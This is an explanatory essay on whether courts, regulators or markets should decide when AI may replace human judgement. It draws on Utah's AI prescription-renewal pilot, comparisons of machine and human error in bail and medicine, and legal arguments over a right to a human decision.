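# Who should decide when AI may replace human judgement: courts, regulators or the market

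## What has to be decided and who can decide it

Machines now make or shape many decisions that people used to make alone. Banks use software to score loan applications, hospitals use it to read scans, benefits agencies use it to sort claims, and some judges see a computed risk score before sentencing. Some institution has to decide when a machine may replace a person's judgement, when it may not, and when it must. Courts, regulators and the market can each decide this. A legislature can also decide it directly, or choose which of them will.

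Renewing a repeat prescription shows what the choice involves. A patient with high blood pressure takes the same tablet for years, and every few months somebody has to authorise the next supply. State and federal laws in the United States limit prescribing to licensed medical professionals. In January 2026 Utah made an exception and let the company Doctronic offer renewals through an AI chatbot, at first with a doctor approving each one. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the chatbot asks about the patient's medicines and history, checks a national pharmacy database and, if it finds no problem, sends the prescription to a local pharmacy.

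This arrangement raises the questions of whether a doctor or the software decides each case, and who gets to make that choice. Utah's medical board and state officials disagreed on both. In an April letter to the state, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the chatbot on the grounds that every renewal calls for clinical reassessment. It also objected to how the state had introduced the programme, which the board had heard of only once it was live. Officials replied a day later in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, that the legislature had created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 with a mandate to waive rules for trials, and that the board's role was advisory. They declined to suspend the programme.

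Each question needs its own evidence. Proof that the chatbot makes fewer mistakes than doctors would not show that an AI policy office was the right body to allow it, and a valid mandate from the legislature does not make the renewals safe. The legal scholar Neil Komesar opens *Imperfect Alternatives* (1996) with a part titled "Deciding Who Decides", and argues that choosing the institution to pursue a goal matters as much as choosing the goal.

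How a machine is described sometimes determines who has authority over it. American states oversee medical professionals, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical technology. Doctronic's executives regard their software as part of the practice of medicine, which would put it under Utah's authority. Some experts believe it falls under the FDA's authority instead. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, so for now the decision is Utah's.

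### Five possible answers

For any task, the question of who decides the case has five possible answers.

| Answer | What happens in the individual case | For a repeat prescription |
|---|---|---|
| Machine forbidden | A person decides without it | Only a licensed prescriber may handle the request |
| Machine advises | A person sees the output, then decides | Software flags a drug interaction and a doctor signs or refuses |
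| Machine decides, with appeal to a person | The output takes effect unless someone challenges it | Software refuses a renewal and the patient can ask for a doctor |
| Machine decides alone | The output takes effect and nobody reconsiders its merits | Software grants or refuses, and the request ends there |
| Machine required | Nobody may decide without it | A pharmacy may not release the drug until software has checked it |

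Decision support is a machine-generated score or recommendation that a person considers before deciding, such as a risk score that a judge reads before sentencing. An automated decision takes effect before anyone has considered the individual case, such as an online loan refusal that arrives seconds after the application. A doctor who checks a prescription renewal that a machine approved and the pharmacy filled the day before is therefore reviewing an automated decision, however careful the check.

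Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, draw similar distinctions for government agencies in the United States. A machine can supply an input to an official, set a default that stands unless a person overrides it in a particular case, or make the final decision subject only to court review. Their default is a wider category than an appeal, because an official can override a default unprompted, whereas an appeal depends on the affected person learning of the decision and objecting to it. Coglianese and Lai also mention the answers at either end of the table. They note that some local governments have restricted police use of facial recognition, and they expect that the law may eventually require agencies to use algorithms for some tasks. Such duties already exist in aviation, where authorities require large airliners to carry collision-avoidance equipment.

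Each answer applies to one task, and a small change in the task requires a new decision. Utah's January agreement covered only renewals. In October, the state separately approved another company's software to write first prescriptions for acne under physician oversight, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). A single rule can also combine answers, for example by permitting software to grant routine renewals but requiring it to pass difficult ones to a doctor. A hospital may have to run every prescription through an interaction checker and still leave the doctor free to ignore the warning, so a requirement to use a machine does not by itself establish whose view prevails when the two disagree.

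Permission to use AI also does not ensure that people use it. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) draws on 16 interviews with practitioners and researchers in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. It distinguishes an organisation's choice to buy a tool, a professional's choice to consult it, and how often that professional then replaces an initial judgement with the tool's output. A regulator that permits decision support settles none of these, and even after a hospital buys a program, its doctors may never open it.

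### What each institution can do

Courts act on disputes brought to them. They can award damages to someone harmed by a machine or by a professional relying on one. They can admit or exclude a machine's output as evidence, such as a breath-test reading in a drink-driving trial. They can also quash a public authority's decision, which removes its legal effect.

The standard of care is the conduct that a court requires of a reasonable person or professional, and anyone who falls below it is negligent. A doctor who renews a prescription for a blood thinner without asking about bleeding may fall below it. So may a doctor who trusts software too readily or, in principle, one who unreasonably refuses to use it. In judicial review, a court examines whether a public authority decided lawfully, not whether it decided well. A judge might quash a refusal of benefits because no law allowed the agency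 to hand the decision to software, without finding that the applicant deserved the money.

Courts cannot decide a question until someone brings them a case. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello said courts had not worked out liability for mistakes made by the chatbot in the Utah experiment, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

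Regulators can act before anyone comes to harm. They license people and firms, approve or ban products, and fine those who break the rules. They can also suspend some rules for a named firm during a limited, supervised trial, called a regulatory sandbox. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes one in which Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic. A regulator has only the powers that a legislature has given it, and a machine near the boundary between two regulators' powers may need approval from both or from only one.

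"The market" is shorthand for many separate choices. A clinic decides whether to adopt a program, a patient tries the chatbot or books an appointment, a seller sets a price, and an insurer quotes a premium or refuses the risk. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI. If so, an insurer has put a price on the chatbot's mistakes before any court has ruled on one. Sellers also use contracts to move risk on to their customers. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", a clause that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed to strike out. Buyers and sellers cannot lawfully authorise what a statute forbids, but where no rule applies they decide by default. A government that does nothing has in effect chosen to let them decide.

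A legislature can decide for itself whether to forbid, permit or require the use of a machine for a specific task, or it can assign that decision to someone else. Utah's legislature assigned it by creating an office with power to waive rules. A bill introduced in the US Congress in January 2025 would do some of both. According to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025), it would let AI qualify as a prescriber, but only if the state involved authorised it and the FDA approved it. If a legislature does nothing, existing laws still apply. The laws that reserve prescribing to licensed professionals rest on a principle more than a century old, and they exclude software that the early drafters could hardly have had in mind.

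These powers differ in timing. Control before the event means rules, licences or approvals that somebody must meet before using a machine. For example, a regulator may test renewal software before patients use it. Control after the event means liability or review following a harm or a disputed decision, such as when a patient sues over a renewal that caused a bleed. Regulators act mostly before the event and courts mostly after it, but regulators can also impose fines afterwards, and fear of a lawsuit can lead a company to change a product before release. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), made with Doctronic and the licensing division, contains both kinds of control. It relaxes specified rules for 12 months on condition that the company follows a safety protocol, and leaves anyone whom the software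 harms free to seek a legal remedy.

Shaffer (2013), writing about Komesar's work, observes that courts, regulators and markets each reflect biases in who takes part, so the choice between them has to be comparative.

### Wrong answers in either direction

An institution can go wrong by trusting a bad machine. A chatbot that can read only pharmacy dispensing records may renew a drug for a patient whose laboratory results show that the kidneys have begun to fail. The medical board feared this kind of error, in which patients who keep refilling prescriptions without assessment stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

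The opposite mistake is to keep a human whose judgement is worse than the AI's. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy noted in its memorandum that in ordinary primary care, a covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests with limited review of each patient's recent results. The office conceded that precise national figures on the depth of that review are scarce. It also cited an estimate that links the failure to take medication as prescribed with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. People miss their medicine for many reasons, including cost and forgetfulness, so easier renewals could prevent only some of those deaths, and nobody has yet measured how many. About three months after the launch, the state's page for the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit.

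The harm from replacing human judgement too early is easier to notice than the harm from replacing it too late. A patient harmed by software can point to a date, a product and a company. A patient harmed by an overworked doctor while better software went unused will rarely know there was an alternative, and someone who ran out of tablets while waiting for an appointment may not appear in any incident report. An institution that hears only about harms from machines will tend to keep people in place too long, while one that hears mainly from the machines' sellers is likely to replace them too soon.

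Mistakes also do more harm in some tasks than in others. Coglianese and Lai suggest that a postal service might accept a few more errors in sorting letters in return for much lower costs, but they see the same trade-off as very different when the task is detecting safety risks on offshore oil rigs.

### The order of work

Whoever assigns the decision to courts, regulators or the market can start by measuring how often the AI errs and how often the people who now decide err on the same cases. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether it is riskier to use the AI or to exclude it. Another question is whether accuracy is the right test at all, since someone who loses a benefit or goes to prison may have a claim to reasons or a hearing even if the AI rarely errs.

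The next choice is between courts, regulators and the market, and it determines which tools are available. Courts can hear lawsuits after harm, apply rules on what counts as proof, and review the decisions of public authorities. Regulators can approve a machine before anyone uses it, or give it priority over a pilot or driver. Buyers, sellers and insurers use contracts, prices and premiums. The requirement that a human take part comes after these, because courts, regulators and private buyers can each impose it, and because it achieves little unless that person has the authority, information and time to change the outcome.

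## Comparing the machine with the people it would replace

Both sides in the Utah dispute made claims about error, but a machine's error rate means little without the error rate of the people it would replace. A chatbot that wrongly renews 2 prescriptions in 100 would reduce errors if it replaced a clinic that wrongly renews 4, but increase them if it replaced a clinic that wrongly renews 1.

A fair comparison takes five steps. The evaluator defines the decision and the outcome to measure, tests the people and the machine on the same cases, counts both false positives and false negatives, weighs one kind of error against the other, and runs the test on the population and in the conditions where the machine would be used.

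### From the question to the count

Fixing the decision means stating exactly what the machine would do, for example renew a prescription or refer the patient to a doctor. The outcome is the later fact that shows whether the decision was right, such as a bleed within three months. Records often hold only a substitute for that fact. A court may want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but police files contain arrests, which depend partly on where officers patrol. Some decisions also depend on more than a fact. *Judging facts, judging norms* gives the example of courts that use predictions of reoffending to reach judgements about bail, and questions whether a system built to predict facts is suited to making those judgements.

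The human baseline is a measure of how well the people who now make the decision perform on the same cases as the machine, without seeing its answers. The systematic review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* covers a study of 102,059 online primary-care visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the software's list 84.2% of the time, and its top suggestion 60.9% of the time. The clinicians had access to the list, so these figures show how often they agreed with the software, not how often either was right.

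A false positive is acting when there was no need to, such as denying bail to someone who would have come back to court. A false negative is failing to act when there was a need, such as releasing someone who then disappears. A single accuracy figure counts both errors as if they did equal harm.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

A simple formula keeps them apart:

**Expected loss = (false negatives × cost of each) + (false positives × cost of each) + cost of deciding**

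The cost of deciding includes salaries, software and the time people spend waiting for an answer. The option with the lower expected loss is better, judged only by the costs included in the calculation.

In an invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 cases are positive, meaning they call for action. The human misses 200 and raises 450 false alarms, while the machine misses 100 and raises 900. The table measures loss in units of one false alarm and leaves out the cost of deciding.

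| | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 200 | 100 |
| False alarms | 450 | 900 |
| All errors | 650 | 1,000 |
| Loss if a miss costs 2 false alarms | 850 | 1,100 |
| Loss if a miss costs 4.5 false alarms | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Loss if a miss costs 10 false alarms | 2,450 | 1,900 |

The human is right in 93.5% of cases and the machine in 90%. But the machine catches 100 positives that the human misses and raises 450 more false alarms, so it is better only if a miss does more than 4.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. A missed cancer may well do more than 4.5 times as much harm as a needless follow-up scan. A benefits agency that would have to accuse 450 more honest claimants to catch 100 more dishonest ones may conclude that the human is better.

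Further testing cannot determine the ratio, so someone must set it by making a value judgement. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) makes a similar distinction in its economic model, in which the software predicts whether a patient has cancer and the user works out whether the patient would benefit from intensive treatment if so. In practice the choice is easy to overlook. Many machines produce a score, and a manufacturer that sets the score at which its product raises an alarm has already chosen a ratio, whether or not it tells the buyer.

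The time and money spent on making decisions can also change the answer. If using the machine saves as much as avoiding 200 false alarms would over the 10,000 cases, the break-even ratio drops from 4.5 to 2.5.

The population can also change the result. Suppose that only 100 of the 10,000 cases are positive, and that the human and the machine keep the same error rates. The machine then catches 10 more positives and produces 495 more false alarms, which raises the break-even ratio to 49.5. Software that is worth using in a specialist clinic, where many patients are ill, may therefore do net harm in a general screening programme.

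### Formulas against clinicians, algorithms against judges

Psychologists were making such comparisons long before modern AI. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl asked whether a trained clinician or a formula makes better predictions from the same facts about a person. He found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl later surveyed 136 studies and almost always found the same result.

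In a 2000 meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians in 6% to 16%. The two performed about equally well in the rest. This literature compares how well each method combines facts that somebody has already collected. People are good at collecting facts, and a formula cannot take into account that a patient has arrived confused or smelling of alcohol unless somebody enters it.

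In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied this question in New York City bail hearings, where a judge decides whether an arrested person waits for trial in jail or at home. They trained a model on past cases to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. According to a digest from the US Bureau of Justice Assistance, also titled *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the risk of failing to appear was the only lawful ground for the decision in non-felony cases.

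The researchers then faced the selective labels problem, which is that outcomes are visible only for defendants whom judges released. If the algorithm would have released someone whom the judge jailed, no record shows whether that person would have come back to court. The researchers could look at released defendants with the same charge and criminal history, but the judge may have jailed this one because of something missing from the file, such as a threat made in the courtroom. Assuming that the jailed defendant would have behaved like the released ones would then make the algorithm look better than it is. Lenders have the same gap in their records, because an applicant whom they refuse never gets the chance to repay.

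Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with the problem partly by using the way courts assign cases. Assignment is close to random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, and the lenient judges' releases show what happens to people whom a strict judge would have jailed. Researchers can start with the defendants whom lenient judges released, have the algorithm jail the riskiest of them until its jailing rate matches that of the strict judges, and compare the results. The outcomes needed are all on record, because everyone the algorithm would release was also released by a judge.

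In one simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here includes missed court dates, because the model predicted failure to appear. All categories of crime fell, including violent crime, and these gains could be achieved while also reducing racial disparities.

These are upper figures from a simulation. Kleinberg and colleagues also acknowledge that judges may have had other aims, and that some may care specifically about violent crime or racial inequity. A judge who jails fewer people to protect their jobs and families has not made a prediction error. Later work by the economist Ashesh Rambachan suggests that differing values do not explain everything. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that Rambachan analysed 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York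 City and found that at least 32% of judges made decisions inconsistent with maximising expected utility. Roughly, this means that no consistent way of weighing the harms of release against the harms of jail would explain those judges' decisions.

The city later spent $2.7 million and five years on a tool that advises judges by scoring how likely a defendant is to return to court. *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial* describes a judge who consulted a perfect score of 25 before releasing a man without bail. Because judges still make the decision, the tool's results cannot confirm what the simulation found about the algorithm deciding alone.

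### Recent comparisons in medicine

Many of the comparisons now come from medicine, and the machine is usually a language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text and writes text in reply. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Doctors with conventional reference sources scored a median of 74% for diagnostic reasoning, and the model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher.

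Written cases are easier for software than real patients are. Advanced models match or beat trained physicians on the board examinations in kidney medicine, but *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* identifies the reliance on multiple-choice questions as a critical limitation of that research. An examination question contains the relevant facts and lists the correct answer among the options, while in a clinic someone has to work out what to ask.

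*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) comes closer to practice. It tested models on records of real emergency visits for chest pain and required them to gather evidence before giving a diagnosis. Four emergency physicians in China diagnosed the same 307 cases. They averaged 2.70 on a scale where the study counted 2 or below as a failure, and their scores varied widely, so the human baseline was far from perfect and depended on which four physicians took part. The physicians also worked from records translated into Chinese and adapted to local practice, so their cases differed slightly from those the models saw.

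When the models failed, they tended to base the diagnosis on a single test value. Doctors who suspect a heart attack repeat the test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, because a rising level matters more than one reading. In the heart attack cases they got wrong, the models had looked at about one troponin result when three were available.

Comparisons between models and physicians depend heavily on how the answers are graded. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), both assessed 60 real outpatient cases, and five senior clinicians rated the answers without knowing which came from a model. This blinding guards against prejudice for or against software. However, the raters scored each answer by how closely it matched expert expectations, so the scores measure agreement with senior practitioners, not whether the patients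 would have recovered. The physicians could also choose cases in their own specialty where feasible, while the models had to assess all 60.

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared eight physicians and a clinical AI system called Doctorina with four general-purpose models on primary-care cases that the researchers constructed. One group of reviewers graded the physicians and Doctorina. Four other reviewers later graded the general-purpose models, and one of them handled 104 of the 150 cases. A gap between the physicians and the general-purpose models could therefore arise because one group graded more strictly than the other. The ranking of the four models is more reliable, because the same reviewer graded all four on any given case.

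Some software already makes medical decisions without a clinician. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* summarises tests of software that screens photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. In a trial of 900 patients in primary-care offices, one system caught 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. The FDA then authorised it to work without a clinician's interpretation. Researchers ran another system on 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in England's national programme, and it caught 95.7% of the cases that needed referral. Using consecutive episodes is a good design because nobody can leave out the blurred images and awkward patients.

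Neither figure includes a human baseline. For many patients, the realistic alternative to autonomous screening is no examination. In a trial among young people with diabetes, autonomous screening raised the examination completion rate to 100%. Studies of doctors who consult a model, such as *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), measure how doctors perform with a model's help, not how the model would perform in their place.

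### Judges and a language model on the same case

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) compared GPT-5, then OpenAI's latest model, with 61 US federal judges by repeating an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had conducted with the judges. The case concerned a car accident that left a passenger badly injured. A court had put her pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, Nebraska law had no cap, and the judge had to decide which state's law applied.

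In half the versions the judge sat in Wyoming, where a firm rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened. In the other half the judge sat in South Dakota, where a looser standard selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The experimenters took that to be the state where both people lived. They also varied where the accident happened and whether the passenger or the driver was more sympathetic.

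GPT-5 reached the designated legal answer in all 200 runs, and the judges did so 52% of the time. Sympathy made no significant difference to either. Dislike of the cap did seem to influence the judges, who applied it in 31% of their decisions when the law called for it in 46%. The 200 runs are one decision-maker answering repeatedly, so they show that GPT-5 is consistent but are little evidence about AI models in general. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but two older models scored only 50%.

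Posner and Saran doubt that every departure was an error. South Dakota's standard leaves room for discretion, and a judge who chose the law of the state where the accident happened may have used that discretion properly. The Wyoming results are harder to defend, because only a third of the judges applied the cap that the rule required when the accident took place in Kansas and the passenger was the sympathetic party. But only about seven or eight judges on average saw each version, and they had 50 minutes and no help from the clerks and colleagues they would have in real cases.

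Posner and Saran leave open at the end of the paper whether following the law more accurately makes the model a better judge. The same question arose in their earlier study, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran 2026), which gave the older GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that 31 federal judges and 91 law students had already considered. Where precedent favoured conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while most of the judges reversed it. The students decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o was a worse judge than the federal judges, reasoning that nobody would rank students above professionals.

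That argument is weaker than it looks, because a likeness on one appeal does not settle who decided it better. Students could apply precedent more faithfully than judges do and still lack other skills the job needs. Posner and Saran's stronger reason for caution is that judges sometimes depart from a rule because following it would produce an unjust or absurd result, and that public confidence in the law may depend on their doing so. They suggest that the New York bail judges may likewise have been adapting a bad rule when they weighed public safety, which the statute excluded. Whether such departures count as errors depends on the outcome the experimenter fixed at the start. GPT-5 wins easily when that outcome is fidelity to the written law. Nobody has run the experiment with justice as the outcome, because there is no agreed way to score it.

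### How comparisons mislead

Sellers often test their products on cases they selected themselves. Warning signs are test cases from the same hospitals and years as the training data, no results from anywhere else, and no information about which patients the seller left out. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* describes a 2023 study that ran several commercial systems for classifying bowel polyps on the same set of cases. The makers had largely not disclosed the make-up of their own data, and the systems' performance differed in ways a buyer could not have learned from the brochures.

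The human side of a comparison can be just as artificial. Comparing a machine with a guideline or a panel of leading specialists assumes a person who follows every guideline, is never tired and has read the whole file, when the actual decision may fall to a junior doctor at the end of a shift. The baseline can also be too low. In a randomised trial of polyp diagnosis, software working alone was no worse than doctors with AI assistance, but overall accuracy was limited, so matching the doctors does not make the software safe. Similarly, *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* cites an earlier test in which the COMPAS risk score was 65% accurate and online participants, who were not judges, averaged 62%.

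An average can hide bad results for a subgroup. An analysis by the news organisation ProPublica found that the COMPAS risk score had a similar overall error rate for Black and white defendants. But among people with no later arrest, it wrongly placed Black defendants in the high-risk group more often than white defendants, as the Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) recounts. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* cites an experiment in which judges read descriptions of defendants, some with a risk score attached. The score lowered the probability of incarceration for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4% and raised it for poor ones from 45.8% to 61.2%. If the two groups were the same size, the average would stay at about 53% with or without the score. The remedy is to count false positives and false negatives separately for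 each group, with enough cases in each for the counts to be reliable.

Comparisons also go out of date. Patients, equipment and record-keeping change after a machine enters service, and its error rate drifts with them. The machines change too. GPT-4o followed the law in 90% of its runs on the car-accident case, and GPT-5 did so in 100%. A shift in the share of cases that a machine flags is an early sign of drift, and a widening gap between its answers and later outcomes is a more reliable one, but someone has to monitor them. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that removing the clinician from the eye-screening process allows more patients to be screened but sacrifices continual feedback. A clinic can restore some of that feedback by having specialists read a random sample of images without seeing the machine's result. The sample has to include patients whom the machine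 cleared, because otherwise selective labels will hide its misses.

Correlated errors are harder to spot, because two decision-makers with nearly the same error rate can pose quite different dangers. GPT-4.1, one of the older models that Posner and Saran tested, followed the law in 50% of its runs, close to the judges' 52%. The judges disagreed with one another, so a litigant could win before one judge and lose before another on the same facts. GPT-4.1 always followed South Dakota's standard and never followed Wyoming's rule, perhaps because it always favoured the state where both people lived. If every court in Wyoming had used it, every litigant with such a case would have received the wrong answer, and an appeal to a second court using the same model would have produced the same error.

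The expected-loss formula adds up errors without regard to whether they fall together. Testers can look for errors that do by sorting cases into types and checking whether the machine fails on nearly all of one type. Using several suppliers may help less than buyers hope, because different models can share a weakness, as they did with single test values in the chest-pain study. One correction can remove a shared error everywhere, whereas nobody can correct the scattered mistakes of several hundred judges that way. But until somebody finds the shared error, it recurs in every case of that type.

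## Deciding whether accuracy is the right test

Suppose a fair comparison shows that a machine does less harm through its errors than the people who now decide. Anyone who concludes from this alone that the machine should take over is relying on four further claims:

1. The decision has a correct answer.
2. Somebody can measure how often each decision-maker reaches it.
3. Replacing the person sacrifices nothing else of weight.
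4. The person affected has no separate claim to a human decision.

All four come close to holding when a city looks for bad water pipes, which is an easier case than most disputed decisions. Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that predicted where the bad pipes were. A crew could check a prediction by digging, and nothing a homeowner said could change what was in the ground. Legal scholar Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) reports that the city nevertheless dropped the tool in 2018 under community pressure and went back to having people choose where to dig, which found bad pipes at a far lower rate.

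### Where the argument can fail

A scan either shows a broken bone or does not, but no comparable fact determines how many years in prison a burglar deserves. Other decisions depend partly on facts that nobody knows how to measure. Huq mentions software that grades teachers, which critics attack because no well-defined outcome measures what a teacher contributes. Such a tool might predict test scores very well and still be a poor measure of teaching.

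Even when an outcome can be measured, someone may also have to decide how to distribute the errors between groups. For example, a score might predict reoffending in two groups of 100 people each, where 50 people in group A and 20 in group B will reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders among those flagged | 30 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| Share of all reoffenders caught | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
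| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the score flags the same share of reoffenders in each. But among people who would not have reoffended, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. As long as the score makes mistakes and the groups reoffend at different rates, no adjustment can equalise all three percentages. Huq treats this as a problem of equity, separate from accuracy, and notes that human judges face it too.

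Some losses appear only across many cases. Staff time limits how often an agency can use its powers, and automation removes that limit. Huq gives the example of armed drones, where keeping a person involved might hold down the number of strikes. Judges also develop the law as they decide cases, whereas a machine may refine its own classifications without publishing a rule that anyone can follow. Huq accepts that such concerns can justify keeping people in particular roles, but considers an individual right to demand a human a poor remedy, because scattered individuals seldom use their rights in ways that restrain a powerful organisation.

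### The case for a human decision

The fourth claim has drawn the most argument, partly because EU data protection law already gives people a qualified right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. One argument for such a right is that people should have a chance to be heard. Huq retells the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who missed out on federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when "one conscientious human being" looked into the result.

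People also want reasons they can answer. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, the legal scholar Courtney Cox (2026) calls this a demand for an aligned explanation, in which the reasons given for a decision are the ones that actually produced it. If an agency tells a claimant that her income is too high when its software relied on her address, she will contest the wrong point in her appeal.

A person can also show mercy, for example by making an exception for someone who missed a deadline while in hospital, even if the rule doesn't allow for one. And a person can bear responsibility for the result. Officials can be questioned, criticised and dismissed, while a program has no job or reputation to lose. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, whom Cox cites, wants robots and algorithms to be traceable to their creators. That would give an injured person someone to hold responsible, but an engineer who set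 up the system years earlier never considered that person's case.

Pasquale also refuses to let people bargain these protections away. The reason is clearest for a tenant who must accept a landlord's standard terms, including automated dispute resolution, to get a home at all. The refusal is less convincing for two construction companies with lawyers. Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, asks whether English law should enforce an AI system's ruling when both sides have agreed to be bound by it. Meliniotis regards adjudication as a human practice of responsible judgement, so better software would not remove the objection. But companies may already settle a dispute on almost any terms, and courts enforce settlements that nobody adjudicated.

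### Huq's reply

Huq argues that the right must mean a person's judgement after the machine has classified someone. A right to just some human involvement would be satisfied automatically, because people choose every machine's goals and training data. Huq then examines the grounds for the right and finds that none supports it in general.

Huq doubts that people are always better off being heard by a person. A hurried official who airs a claimant's failings may humiliate her more than an impersonal program would. Huq also replies that mercy is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it. That doesn't settle the matter, because a prisoner with no right to receive mercy might still have a right to ask somebody who can grant it.

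The reply on reasons is more substantial. Huq argues that what matters is whether the system that classified Taylor was flawed, since even criminal courts accept some wrongful convictions. Huq also argues that human review can add more errors than it removes. Suppose a machine refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly, and a reviewer reverses 80% of the wrong refusals but also 10% of the right ones. If the reviewer looks at every refusal, 40 people get a benefit they were owed and 95 get one they were not, so errors rise from 50 to 105. If only 40 of the wrongly refused and 100 of the rightly refused appeal, the reviewer corrects 32 errors and creates 10, so errors fall from 50 to 28.

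The value of an appeal therefore depends on who uses it and how well the reviewer can tell wrong refusals from correct ones. Huq expects wealth and education to be better predictors of who appeals than the merit of the case. An agency can check this by auditing a sample of its refusals, including those that nobody challenged. It also has to decide how much worse it is to deny someone a benefit they are owed than to pay someone a benefit they are not owed.

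Only some of Huq's evidence that human review does harm concerns accuracy. Studies of probation officers found that their overrides made risk predictions less accurate. Huq also cites federal sentencing after 2005, when the US Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory. Differences between judges grew sharply, and some studies found wider racial disparities. These results are troubling, but they do not measure accuracy. As Huq concedes in a note, calling a disparity unwarranted requires some idea of why we punish.

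Huq tentatively proposes replacing a right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the machine must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards of performance. Any further requirements from due process, privacy and equality have yet to be worked out. The proposal excludes decisions that have too little data, nothing definite to predict, or an ethical component.

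Cary Coglianese argues more broadly in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) that if machines do better on the dimensions that matter, there is at least an initial case against any right to a worse decision by a human. He wants governments to test, validate and repeatedly audit their tools. He expects that people may one day claim a right to a machine's decision, particularly where they now wait years for a human one. His evidence that people can prefer automation includes eBay's automated dispute service, whose users are more inclined to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. But unlike eBay's customers, people applying for disability benefits can't go elsewhere.

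A right to a better system may also be harder to use than a right to a person. Taylor could show that her own file was wrong, but she would have needed the system's data, an expert and probably a lawyer to prove that the whole system was badly calibrated.

### Distrust without reasons

Some opposition to machines may be prejudice. Andrew Keane Woods argues in *Robophobia* that people routinely prefer humans to machines that perform better, and that people die as a result. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the governor shut down the company's programme. Crashes involving human drivers killed 1,010 people on the state's roads that year and prompted no comparable response. Woods also cites studies in which patients chose a human provider even when told that the human was less effective.

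Laws can build in the same preference. Lobel (2024) observes in *Automation Rights* that legislators in the EU and the United States insist on human involvement most strongly where the stakes are highest, despite significant evidence that automation works well in those areas.

Preferring a person is not always a mistake, however. A patient who pays more for a human doctor may be paying for kindness or conversation, and Woods accepts that this can benefit people whose doctors treat them with respect. The preference is a mistake when the patient wants only the right diagnosis and wrongly believes that a human is more likely to provide it. High stakes alone do not justify the preference of Lobel's legislators for a human either, since they also make human errors more harmful.

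### When nobody is sure what "better" means

Cox reopens the debate by asking what a decision-maker should do under normative uncertainty, or uncertainty about what one ought to do even when the facts are clear. She uses this uncertainty to argue against both sides of the debate.

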